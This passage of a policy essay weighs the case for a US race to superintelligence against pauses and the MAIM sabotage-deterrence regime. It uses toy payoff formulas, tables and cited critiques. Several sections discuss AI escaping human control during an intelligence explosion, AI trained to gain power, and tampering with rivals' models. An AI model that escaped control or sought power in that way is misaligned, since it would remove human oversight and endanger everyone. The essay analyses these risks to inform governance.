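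Company leaders may also value success for personal reasons. Replying to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one reader argued that superintelligence could let people live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which gives an individual a strong reason to move fast. The post's author doubted that government leaders take this into account, but thought that heads of AI companies might. The post also notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and argues that, by their own estimates, cooperation with China should be possible. Yet both run companies that are building advanced AI. That could be because they expect others to race, as in a trust game, or because they value winning more than the post assumes, and their stated probabilities don't show which.

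Domestic politics can also favour a pause. According to the post, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. An elected leader who expected voters to punish a reckless race would have a reason to pause that none of these models include. That reason would be less dependable than a high C, since it could disappear with the next election or the first report that a rival had pulled ahead.

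## Testing the case for building it first

Supporters of racing often agree that superintelligence could be catastrophic. But they don't expect rivals to pause, so they think the safest course is for the United States and its allies to build it first and use their lead to take more care than a rival would.

### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and produce decades of military progress in a few years. He compares its owner to the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which fought an Iraqi army of similar size with technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years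 in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

He also fears that nobody could ever remove a dictator who had superintelligence. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might rebel, but robots would obey. If he is right, defeat might be almost as bad as extinction.

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand how much they could gain by getting ahead. He contrasts a halt with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one secret project could overturn the balance. An online reply, *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, says he ignores international coordination. That is unfair, but he does dismiss it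 quickly, and his objection assumes that a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead before anyone stopped it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company refused to build it, others would do so almost as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He changed his position in September 2026, but any proposal for a pause still has to answer this objection.

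Racing is also official US policy, at least in name. In the foreword to the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Yet much of the plan concerns deregulation, electricity supply, and exports of American AI and hardware. A country could lead in these areas without building superintelligence first, so the plan supports Aschenbrenner's race less than its title suggests.

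### Spending a lead on safety

Both writers want the leader to slow down at some point. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to give up part of its lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast recursive self-improvement. It could also move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. Amodei would create the lead by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks this could provide a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own.

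Suppose the last stretch before superintelligence takes 12 months of full effort, and the leader is 12 months ahead of its rival. If the leader puts a third of its effort into safety, it needs 18 months instead of 12. By then it has done the equivalent of six months' full-time safety work. Each of those months shortens its lead by a month, so it still finishes six months before the rival.

If L is the lead and T is the time the stretch would take at full effort, the leader can put at most L/(L + T) of its effort into safety without falling behind. If T is 12 months, that limit is two thirds for a two-year lead but only a seventh for a two-month lead.

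The next table shows how the plan can go wrong. The leader always puts a third of its effort into safety. The rival puts none into safety and otherwise works at the same speed.

| | Leader finishes | Rival finishes | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival is 12 months behind, as expected** | Month 18 | Month 24 | Leader, by 6 months |
| **Rival is really 4 months behind** | Month 18 | Month 16 | Rival, by 2 months |
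| **Spies steal the leader's model in month 9** | Month 18 | Month 15 | Rival, by 3 months |

If the leader misjudges how close its rival is, it loses a race that it would have won by four months at full speed. If it notices the mistake in month 10 and drops all its safety work, it finishes about three weeks ahead, with little more than half of the planned safety work done. A leader that fears making this mistake may never slow down. Racing makes this worse because it encourages secrecy, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, so each side knows less about how close the other is.

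The theft is damaging because by month 9 the leader has covered half the distance, and the rival needs only six more months to cover the rest. If the rival had half as much computing power, it would need 12 months and would finish in month 21, after the leader. Chip controls could therefore protect part of a lead even after a theft, though how much they would help is uncertain. Amodei considers chips the greatest bottleneck for China, but Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that a leading Huawei chip was only two to three times worse for the money than its Nvidia equivalent.

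It is also unclear whether the United States has much of a lead to use for safety work. Aschenbrenner wrote that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Judging by public models, the current lead seems to be a matter of months, closer to two months than to the two years he hoped for.

He also thought that security at American companies was so poor that China could easily steal their most important methods. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, warn that security can't be added at the last minute, because essential infrastructure takes years to build. If the shortest forecasts are right, even an urgent effort might finish too late.

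Finally, the leader has to want to use its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. It has also loosened export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which shortens the lead that Amodei wanted to create.

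### Whether safety research needs more advanced AI

Supporters of racing also argue that alignment research needs more advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons why it might. Methods that work on a weak system may fail on a stronger one, so researchers need strong systems to study. Advanced AI could also do some of the research itself. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher as capable as a human and use it to help align more powerful systems, but disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

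In reply, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers stay safe as long as they don't build AI more capable than they can handle. Tests can show that they are about to exceed that limit, but this helps only if they can stop. A race makes stopping much harder, so it wastes a lot of the safety research that is supposed to make racing safe.

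Speed also leaves researchers less time to learn from each generation of models. If racing doubles the pace, they have half as long to study one generation before the next replaces it. Laws and international agreements take time too, and better AI may not speed them up much.

The need for advanced models is therefore a reason to choose carefully when to pause, but not a reason to build superintelligence first. Today's systems may already be good enough to make a pause productive. If they are speeding up progress at Anthropic as much as Lifland and colleagues estimated, they should also be able to help with alignment. But they may be less useful there, because it is harder to check whether a safety method will work on superintelligence than whether a new model scores higher on a test. Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, so nobody knows whether six months of extra safety work, or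 even six years, would be enough.

### Whether winning would bring dominance

The strongest reason to race is that the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. Very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country with only today's AI, but not one with slightly weaker AI. The winner would then need a large lead, which is hard to keep. Followers can train their models on the leader's outputs, steal its weights or sabotage its data centres. Pushing the frontier forward may also be harder than catching up.

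Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that advances in AI will quickly produce military dominance. An army would still need huge numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to solve this problem. He thinks that even before they do, superhuman hacking or a limited number of drones that threatened enemy leaders might be enough.

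Amodei adds that a country might fall without having a clear reason to use its nuclear weapons. An attacker could rely on surveillance and propaganda, or send a drone swarm and gamble that the victim would not respond with a nuclear strike. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence.

An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one, and Amodei worries that nobody could then catch up with the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people are also most likely to lose control during such an explosion, and a country that has lost control of its AI doesn't dominate anyone. This risk makes winning the race less attractive, but losing would still be dangerous because the rival might keep control of its AI.

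Dominance is therefore possible but far from certain, and the uncertainty does not clearly favour racing. If superintelligence doesn't bring dominance, a country that holds back can catch up later. If it does, rivals have a strong motive to attack before the leader builds it.

### How a race could backfire

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end in an American defeat, a war or a loss of control.

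Aschenbrenner himself gives good reasons to fear that the United States could lose the race. He expects the largest data centres to need about 100 gigawatts of power, and notes that in a decade China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He thinks China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms if it made a serious effort. If racing provoked that effort, the United States might lose a lead it would otherwise have kept.

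War could begin by miscalculation, because the power of a rival's AI is harder to measure than the number of its missiles, and both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues see some reasons to doubt that a state would attack just to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

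Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid war by offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

The deal's timing is a serious weakness, because China would have the strongest motive to attack just when it realized it was about to lose. It would also have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States was dominant. Aschenbrenner compares the deal to the one behind nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries without nuclear weapons received help with peaceful nuclear technology. But that deal did not require the Soviet Union to give up its arsenal. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would make such a deal more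 credible if the technology arrived in time.

Even a victory without war could end in tyranny at home. Amodei fears that democracies with advanced AI could use it to seize or abuse power, and he ranks only the Chinese Communist Party as a greater worry. AI weapons and surveillance need few people to run them, so a leader could get around the safeguards that normally stop a government from turning its forces on its own citizens.

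### Whether China is racing

Racing makes most sense if China will race regardless of what the United States does. Aschenbrenner admitted he did not know the Chinese government's intentions, but he expected it to make an all-out effort once AI began to automate software engineering and earn enormous revenues. By January 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing almost all the code for some engineers at Anthropic. Yet in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no obvious public sign of an all-out Chinese effort.

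Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely heavily on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that US-associated actors had created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to build advanced AI. By their account, he found no support for it in Chinese rhetoric or in the public evidence on investment and resources. They add that researchers still move between countries and that many leading models have open weights, which would be strange in an all-out race. Moonshot's promise to publish the weights of its latest model is consistent with their argument.

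Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba has a roadmap towards superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But Alibaba's roadmap is not government policy, and American companies announce similar plans.

The case that China is not racing is good but not conclusive. The two papers share two authors and both depend on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they don't independently confirm each other. A secret state project would not show up in speeches, although its data centres would be hard to hide. The story of a race helps American technology companies resist regulation, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make those claims false.

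China could also start racing later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that an American race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy by convincing China that it has to race too. The evidence so far doesn't show how China would respond to a serious offer of a joint pause.

It is also unclear what China would do if it won. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, argues that the danger to other countries depends on whether a government is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. Aschenbrenner points to China's threats against Taiwan and its wish for a world order centred on itself. These are evidence of regional aggression, but not of a plan to conquer the world.

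Amodei replies to a narrower version of this doubt. He argues that even if no country could conquer the others, an autocracy with powerful AI could repress its own people, perhaps permanently. That would be terrible, but an American victory would not necessarily prevent it. Aschenbrenner's deal, with its promise not to interfere, would leave the Chinese government in charge at home.

### What has to be true for racing to be the better choice

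Both sides of this debate take seriously the possibility that very powerful AI will arrive soon, and nobody can enforce a halt today. For racing to be the safest course, much more would have to be true. China would have to refuse a pause or be certain to cheat on one, and a Chinese victory would have to be nearly as bad as losing control of superintelligence. The American lead would have to be safe from theft and long enough to allow extra safety work, and the government would have to choose to use it that way. That work would have to be enough, and China would have to accept defeat without going to war.

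All of these premises are disputed. The weakest at present is that the United States has a long and secure lead. Without that lead, supporters of racing have to argue that a hastily built American superintelligence would be better than a hastily built Chinese one. That may be true, but only if the winner keeps control of the system, since otherwise it hardly matters who built it.

The premise that China would refuse to pause is the easiest to test, because the United States could propose a pause without first giving up its lead. If China were certain to race regardless, the case for racing would be much stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case, because they don't think any rival is certain to race.

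Some measures make sense whether or not these premises hold. Better security would protect a lead and make it harder for others to break a pause with stolen weights. Sharing safety research would also help, since no country benefits if a rival loses control. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Chip controls are more awkward because, although they can lengthen a lead without making the leader any less careful, China may see them as proof that the race has begun.

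## Testing deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that cannot count on its rival to pause might threaten to sabotage the rival's project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that major powers would make such threats anyway, and argued that governments could turn the threats into a fairly stable regime, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their strategy also included keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive, but the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes MAIM as its linchpin.

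### Why a rival would act, and how

Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and China is not. The United States may be able to dominate China if it keeps control of the system, and the system threatens everyone, including China, if it doesn't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that China would rather disable the project than wait to see which happens, and that the United States would do the same in China's place. A state that expects to be sabotaged has much less reason to start such a project.

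MAIM's proponents most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), the main reply to MAIM's critics, calls this the most plausible path to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control.

A rival would begin with espionage, which governments already practise. It could then interfere covertly, for instance by degrading a training run, and move on to open cyberattacks if that failed. Physical attacks on data centres would come later. The escalation ladder ends with wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the racing state a chance to back down, and lets the rival show that it is serious before it does something it can't undo.

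Hendrycks and Khoja think that capable states could carry out these threats now. The most advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could cut off the best chips for months or years.

MAIM's supporters want governments to tell each other what would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate. They want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also advise against fortifying AI projects so heavily that a rival takes it as preparation for a bid for dominance. States would also open their projects to some inspection. A minimal version needs no treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja say the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

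### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), the policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make MAD work and checked whether MAIM has each one.

| What MAD relies on | Nuclear weapons | Sabotage of AI projects |
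|---|---|---|
| **A clear trigger** | A nuclear attack | Gradual progress with no obvious line |
| **Warning** | The victim can see missiles coming | A project may be secret, or its power hard to judge |
| **Knowing who attacked** | Clear | AI could disguise who is behind an attack |
| **Ability to hit back after a first strike** | Very likely | Unknown |
| **A response that works** | Very likely | Projects could move or rebuild |
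| **Weapons that stay under control** | Very hard to launch by accident | Advanced AI might escape control |
| **Shared understanding** | Both sides know the logic | Few governments have adopted it |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this comparison is irrelevant. They argue that a state under MAIM doesn't need forces that survive a first strike, because it acts before the rival's project is complete rather than retaliating after an attack, as in MAD. The racing state also doesn't need to know who sabotaged it, because the prospect of losing the project discourages it regardless of who is responsible. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have not fully matched reality.

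They are right about retaliation and attribution. Untraceable sabotage may even be easier to threaten, since the victim does not know whom to punish. But acting first makes warning and a clear trigger more important, because the state that acts must judge a danger that has not yet arrived. Mazarr adds that nuclear peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

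Fear of a shared catastrophe may also restrain AI developers less than it restrains nuclear powers. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way, in which the winner takes almost everything and a failure ruins both sides. A state that waits is still ruined if its rival deploys a faulty system. The prospect of ruin therefore counts equally against waiting and deploying, so in this model a worse catastrophe does not slow the race.

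Tan's conclusion holds only if a rival would keep racing even when others paused, so that waiting makes nobody safer. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, pausing does reduce the danger, and a state will hold back if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. If a race did meet Tan's conditions, though, only a penalty that fell specifically on the racing state, such as sabotage, would deter it. Tan himself proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize.

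### When a state would hold back

Suppose that finishing superintelligence is worth V to a state, that being stopped costs it L, and that restraint is worth nothing extra. If a rival detects and stops the project in time with probability p, going ahead is worth

(1 − p) × V − p × L

The state does better to hold back when

p > V/(V + L)

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are illustrative. If V = 10 and L = 5, p must exceed two thirds for the threat to deter. That is hard to achieve because the rival has to both detect the project and stop it. If intelligence services detected 80% of projects and sabotage stopped 80% of those, p would be 64%, just below the threshold. Fear of losing control makes deterrence easier by lowering V. A state worried enough to value finishing at only 5 would hold back once p exceeded 50%.

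Restraint also has to be worth something. Let B be the benefit of holding back, and let q be the chance that the rival attacks a state that is complying. The condition becomes

p > (V − B + qL)/(V + L)

The table starts from the same V and L and changes one thing at a time.

| | p must exceed |
|---|---|
| **Restraint is worth nothing extra, and is safe** | 67% |
| **Restraint brings benefits worth 3** | 47% |
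| **A complying state has a 20% chance of being attacked** | 73% |
| **Sabotage causes only a short delay, costing 1** | 91% |
| **Restraint costs as much as being sabotaged** | 100% |

The last row corresponds to an objection in RAND's critique of MAIM, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr. They argued that a state which halts its own programme loses essentially what it would lose to sabotage, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid that loss.

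Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still be useful against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused all talks and kept going, others would at least know its intentions. These gains are real, but they only slow a race and make its participants' intentions clearer. To deter a determined state, MAIM has to leave it something to lose, such as the freedom to develop and profit from AI below the forbidden level.

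### Whether the rival would carry out its threat

A threat deters only if the state that makes it would rather act than wait. Suppose the rival loses D if the leader wins, and d is the chance of that happening if nobody interferes. Sabotage prevents it with probability s, but brings retaliation with an expected cost of R. Acting is better than waiting when

s × d × D > R

The next table uses D = 10 and made-up probabilities to show how the limit might change as a project advances.

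| | Leader wins if nobody interferes (d) | Sabotage works (s) | Rival acts if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 10% | 80% | 0.8 |
| **Middle** | 50% | 60% | 3.0 |
| **Late** | 90% | 20% | 1.8 |

Early on, the project is vulnerable, but the rival isn't yet sure it is dangerous. Near the end, the danger is clear, but the leader has had time to fortify the project and may have very capable AI to defend it. The rival is willing to act only in the middle if R is 2, and never if R is 4. A leader who knows the rival will never be willing to act can ignore the threat.

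Nuclear weapons can easily make R too large. If a nuclear war would be ten times as bad for the rival as domination, a 3% chance of causing one is enough to remove the rival's reason to act in the middle period. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. To protect its project, a state could make more such threats, which would deter sabotage instead of deterring the race.

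Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to see the danger in time. Intelligence agencies need little persuading, since they spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. That is a good reason to expect espionage and perhaps covert interference. But political leaders would decide whether to attack a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, and Rendall and colleagues note that these leaders may still dismiss the danger.

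In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to happen. He puts the chance that China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence at about 70%. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. All three figures are one person's judgement, but the result would still be only 39% if each were ten points higher, and it would be 15% if each were ten points lower.

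His estimate matters because the strongest defence of MAIM is that states will sabotage each other's projects whatever anyone recommends. If such sabotage is not inevitable, governments that adopt MAIM may be adding an avoidable danger.

### Whether progress can be observed

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the most detailed case that rivals could not see enough of each other's AI progress for deterrence to work. Chips, data centres and computing power are fairly easy to watch, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much and is harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost it much less than leading American models. The release surprised senior US officials and many American developers, even though DeepSeek had not been running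 a secret weapons programme.

Progress could also come in bursts, too fast for spies to report it and leaders to decide what to do. The work may be spread over many companies and sites. Arnold thinks China currently has the easier task of spying, because Western companies are poorly protected and open societies restrict their own counterintelligence more. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to lie about how much progress it has made. The spying that lets a state monitor a rival can also let it steal the rival's methods, so the rival may see monitoring as an attempt to win.

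A state may miss a real bid for superintelligence and end up dominated, or it may mistake a large cloud-computing project for such a bid and attack a country that was doing nothing forbidden. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance of a real bid, that intelligence services notice 80% of real bids, and that they raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Then only about 30% of their alarms would be genuine. Waiting for better evidence would reduce the false alarms but leave less time in which sabotage could work.

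Arnold describes how this could lead to a spiral. If each side expects to be attacked once the other thinks it is close, each has a reason to attack first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr likewise warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond, and they think inspections would make mistakes rarer. The first part of this reply is weaker than the second, because MAIM can make a false alarm more dangerous. In an ordinary race, a false alarm may lead a government only to spend more, but it can start a war if the government has already promised to attack. Inspections would reduce this danger, provided that both governments agreed to them before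 the first crisis.

### Where to draw the line

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, sets out seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three of them concern red lines, the points that a state warns its rival not to cross. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the state must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and both must know where the line is.

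He doubts that a ban on fully automated AI research meets these conditions. AI already does part of the work, and its share is likely to grow smoothly. A company could cross the line in many small steps, with no clear moment of crossing and no single step large enough to justify an attack. Analysts call this salami slicing. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training or better tools.

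Suppose a foreign government learned that AI had doubled the pace of a company's research. It would have to decide whether to act at once, wait until the pace had tripled, or wait until AI was doing all the research. It would also have to trust its own estimate of the pace, made without the company's help.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, deterrence does not need a precise threshold for retaliation. US generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney points out that Russian pilots stay cautious near NATO countries even though nobody has announced exactly what would get them shot down.

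Vague lines can deter. But in both examples the victim can see an event, such as a blackout or an aircraft in its airspace, and then judge how serious it is. With superintelligence, the rival has to act before the event, on technical evidence that its own experts may dispute. Vagueness also makes it harder for a careful state to know that it is safe, which raises q in the earlier calculation.

Supporters of MAIM say the threat of sabotage would pressure rivals into allowing inspections, but Abecassis also points out that without inspections, a state may be unable to see the activity it is threatening to punish. To force inspections, it would have to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets outside AI, which is closer to blackmail than to self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start from what they learn by espionage and make their lines more precise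 as they talk. This seems workable if relations are reasonably good, but that is also when the threat is least necessary.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes a forbidden action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. Denial usually provokes less escalation. Abecassis argues that MAIM looks like denial, but that its sabotage probably can't set developers back enough to work as denial. Developers monitor training closely and keep earlier versions of a model, so they may lose only some of their progress when a run is damaged. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the ones it could have reached.

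He has also watched people play the American and Chinese governments in tabletop exercises. The two sides often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued developing AI more slowly. He had not seen a game in which any kind of attack halted development. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they show how constant, low-level sabotage could become normal without either government stopping AI development.

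Physical attacks would do more damage, but Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that a small number of very large sites matter most. Delaney partly agrees, because computing power is still centralized and would be slow and expensive to rebuild or protect. He adds that a rival could make a model's owner afraid to use it for military work by tampering with the model or merely claiming to have done so. On balance, sabotage looks able to delay a rival's AI development but not to prevent it permanently.

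The regime also requires projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might advise companies not to aim for the highest level of security, so that rivals can watch them and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. This conflicts with the need to protect model weights from thieves and terrorists, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to do. A company can't easily leave a weakness that only a responsible foreign government could exploit.

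Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a well-funded project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its own security weaknesses. If so, covert interference and cyberattacks might stop working, and a rival could then threaten only missile strikes.

### How sabotage could lead to war

The ladder is meant to prevent a sudden jump to war, and gradual steps would help each side see how serious the other is. But the target learns little from the lowest steps if they stay secret, because a developer whose training run fails may blame a bug. Rendall and colleagues warn that hidden cyberattacks could also lead a state to enter a confrontation unaware that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

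At higher levels of escalation, the racing state may see an attack on its largest data centres as an attack on its economy and armed forces, because the same facilities serve both. It might retaliate with a similar attack, and the rival would then have to escalate further or accept defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training a dangerous system at a data centre, and fires missiles at the centre because its threat would otherwise lose all credibility.

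They also observe that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A president who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not expect anyone to start a war over it, and may order the next training run without realizing that a rival regards it as an existential threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence has to be compared with an unrestrained race, in which frightened states might escalate even earlier. RAND's researchers had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence. Even if they are right, the sabotaged state may disagree, and its leaders will decide how to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't tell whether deterrence or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war, and the evidence doesn't settle the question.

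Deterrence could also affect the danger from AI itself. It gives researchers more time to work on alignment. But a government that expects a long contest may want AI systems good at gaining power over a determined enemy, and such systems would be especially dangerous if they escaped control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report this concern but note that governments would probably train AI to favour their own side anyway.

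### More than two powers

MAIM's supporters mostly write about the United States and China, but other states could join in. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack an American project, because Russia has little hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

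Additional rivals make a forbidden project more likely to fail. Suppose each rival has a 45% chance of detecting and stopping it. One rival alone falls well short of the two-thirds chance needed in the original example, but two acting independently would stop the project 70% of the time, and three would stop it 83% of the time. In practice their chances would not be independent, because they would be watching the same signs and could all miss the same secret site. Each might also wait for another to act and face the retaliation.

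The risk of a false alarm would also grow with the number of rivals. If each of three rivals had a 5% chance per year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a given year would be about 14%. To stay safe, a state would have to satisfy even the most nervous rival. Agreed rules about who judges the evidence would help, but negotiating them among many powers is harder than exchanging threats between two.

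### Reassurance instead of threats

Several later proposals try to remove the motive for attack. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also gather better intelligence on the other, keep up in AI, and make its society and AI infrastructure harder to cripple. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, so no single moment would give one side total dominance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, propose deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

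Resilience conflicts with MAIM because dispersing, hiding and fortifying data centres protects them from a surprise attack but also makes them harder for rivals to inspect or disable. If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, that may be acceptable. But if a recursion can quickly turn a small lead into a large one, resilience would protect the project that others most need to stop. Because Mazarr's strategy keeps both countries advancing, it also does little to prevent a state from losing control of its own system, apart from a broad commitment to work on alignment and control.

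*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the rival's fear of domination more directly. It explores a strategy in which the United States decides not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if its AI would let it defeat them easily. Adversaries might not have to be fully convinced, since a modest increase in their confidence that the United States will show restraint could keep them from going to war. In the earlier formula, this added confidence lowers D and so makes the rival less willing to attack.

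Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such assurances would work, and say that Russia, for example, would not be reassured. Delaney shares this doubt. As a partial remedy, he mentions that the rules governing American AI could forbid it from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a replacement without this safeguard. The United States may be reluctant to accept these limits, and other countries would need a way to check that it had accepted them.

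Deterrence requires reassurance as well as threats. A state will not give up superintelligence to avoid an attack if it expects to be attacked anyway, or if it expects its rival to use the pause to get ahead. So a government that relies on threats also has to show that it will not attack a rival that complies and that it will keep to the same limits itself.

### Whether deterrence can stand alone

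Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, hope it will hold off a destabilizing project for "some years" while states move to a regime they can verify. Delaney also thinks that whether MAIM lasts would depend on verification, because without verification each side faces pressure to break out first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers to need very large data centres less, which would remove the easiest targets for sabotage. Supporters and critics disagree about how dangerous the period before an agreement would be, but they largely agree that deterrence can't replace one.

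An agreement would make the threat more likely to deter. Without one, the earlier figures gave p = 64%, and a 20% chance of being attacked while complying raised the p required for deterrence to 73%. If inspections raised the chance of detection from 80% to 95% and sabotage remained as effective as before, p would be 76%. If the treaty also offered benefits worth 3 and cut the chance of being attacked while complying to 2%, the required p would fall to 47%. The threat, which fell short without an agreement, would then exceed the required level by 29 percentage points, and the parties would be less likely to have to use it.

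It is less certain whether deterrence would bring such an agreement closer. Hendrycks and Khoja call it an organic path to cooperation, since states don't build inspection systems without a strong reason and would accept few limits they couldn't enforce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers threats of sabotage a possible default, but stable only if each side can see enough and do enough damage. Mild threats could create pressure for talks, but an actual attack could just as easily end them by convincing the victim to hide its next project.

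Countries could also use force to uphold an agreement already made, rather than before one exists. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in *TIME* for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That would still risk war, but the members would have agreed in advance what counted as a violation. Abecassis would place the limit much earlier than automated AI research, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors and spies can see these far more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and countries would have more time to respond. However, an earlier limit would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

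## Choosing what an agreement would limit, and when the limits would end

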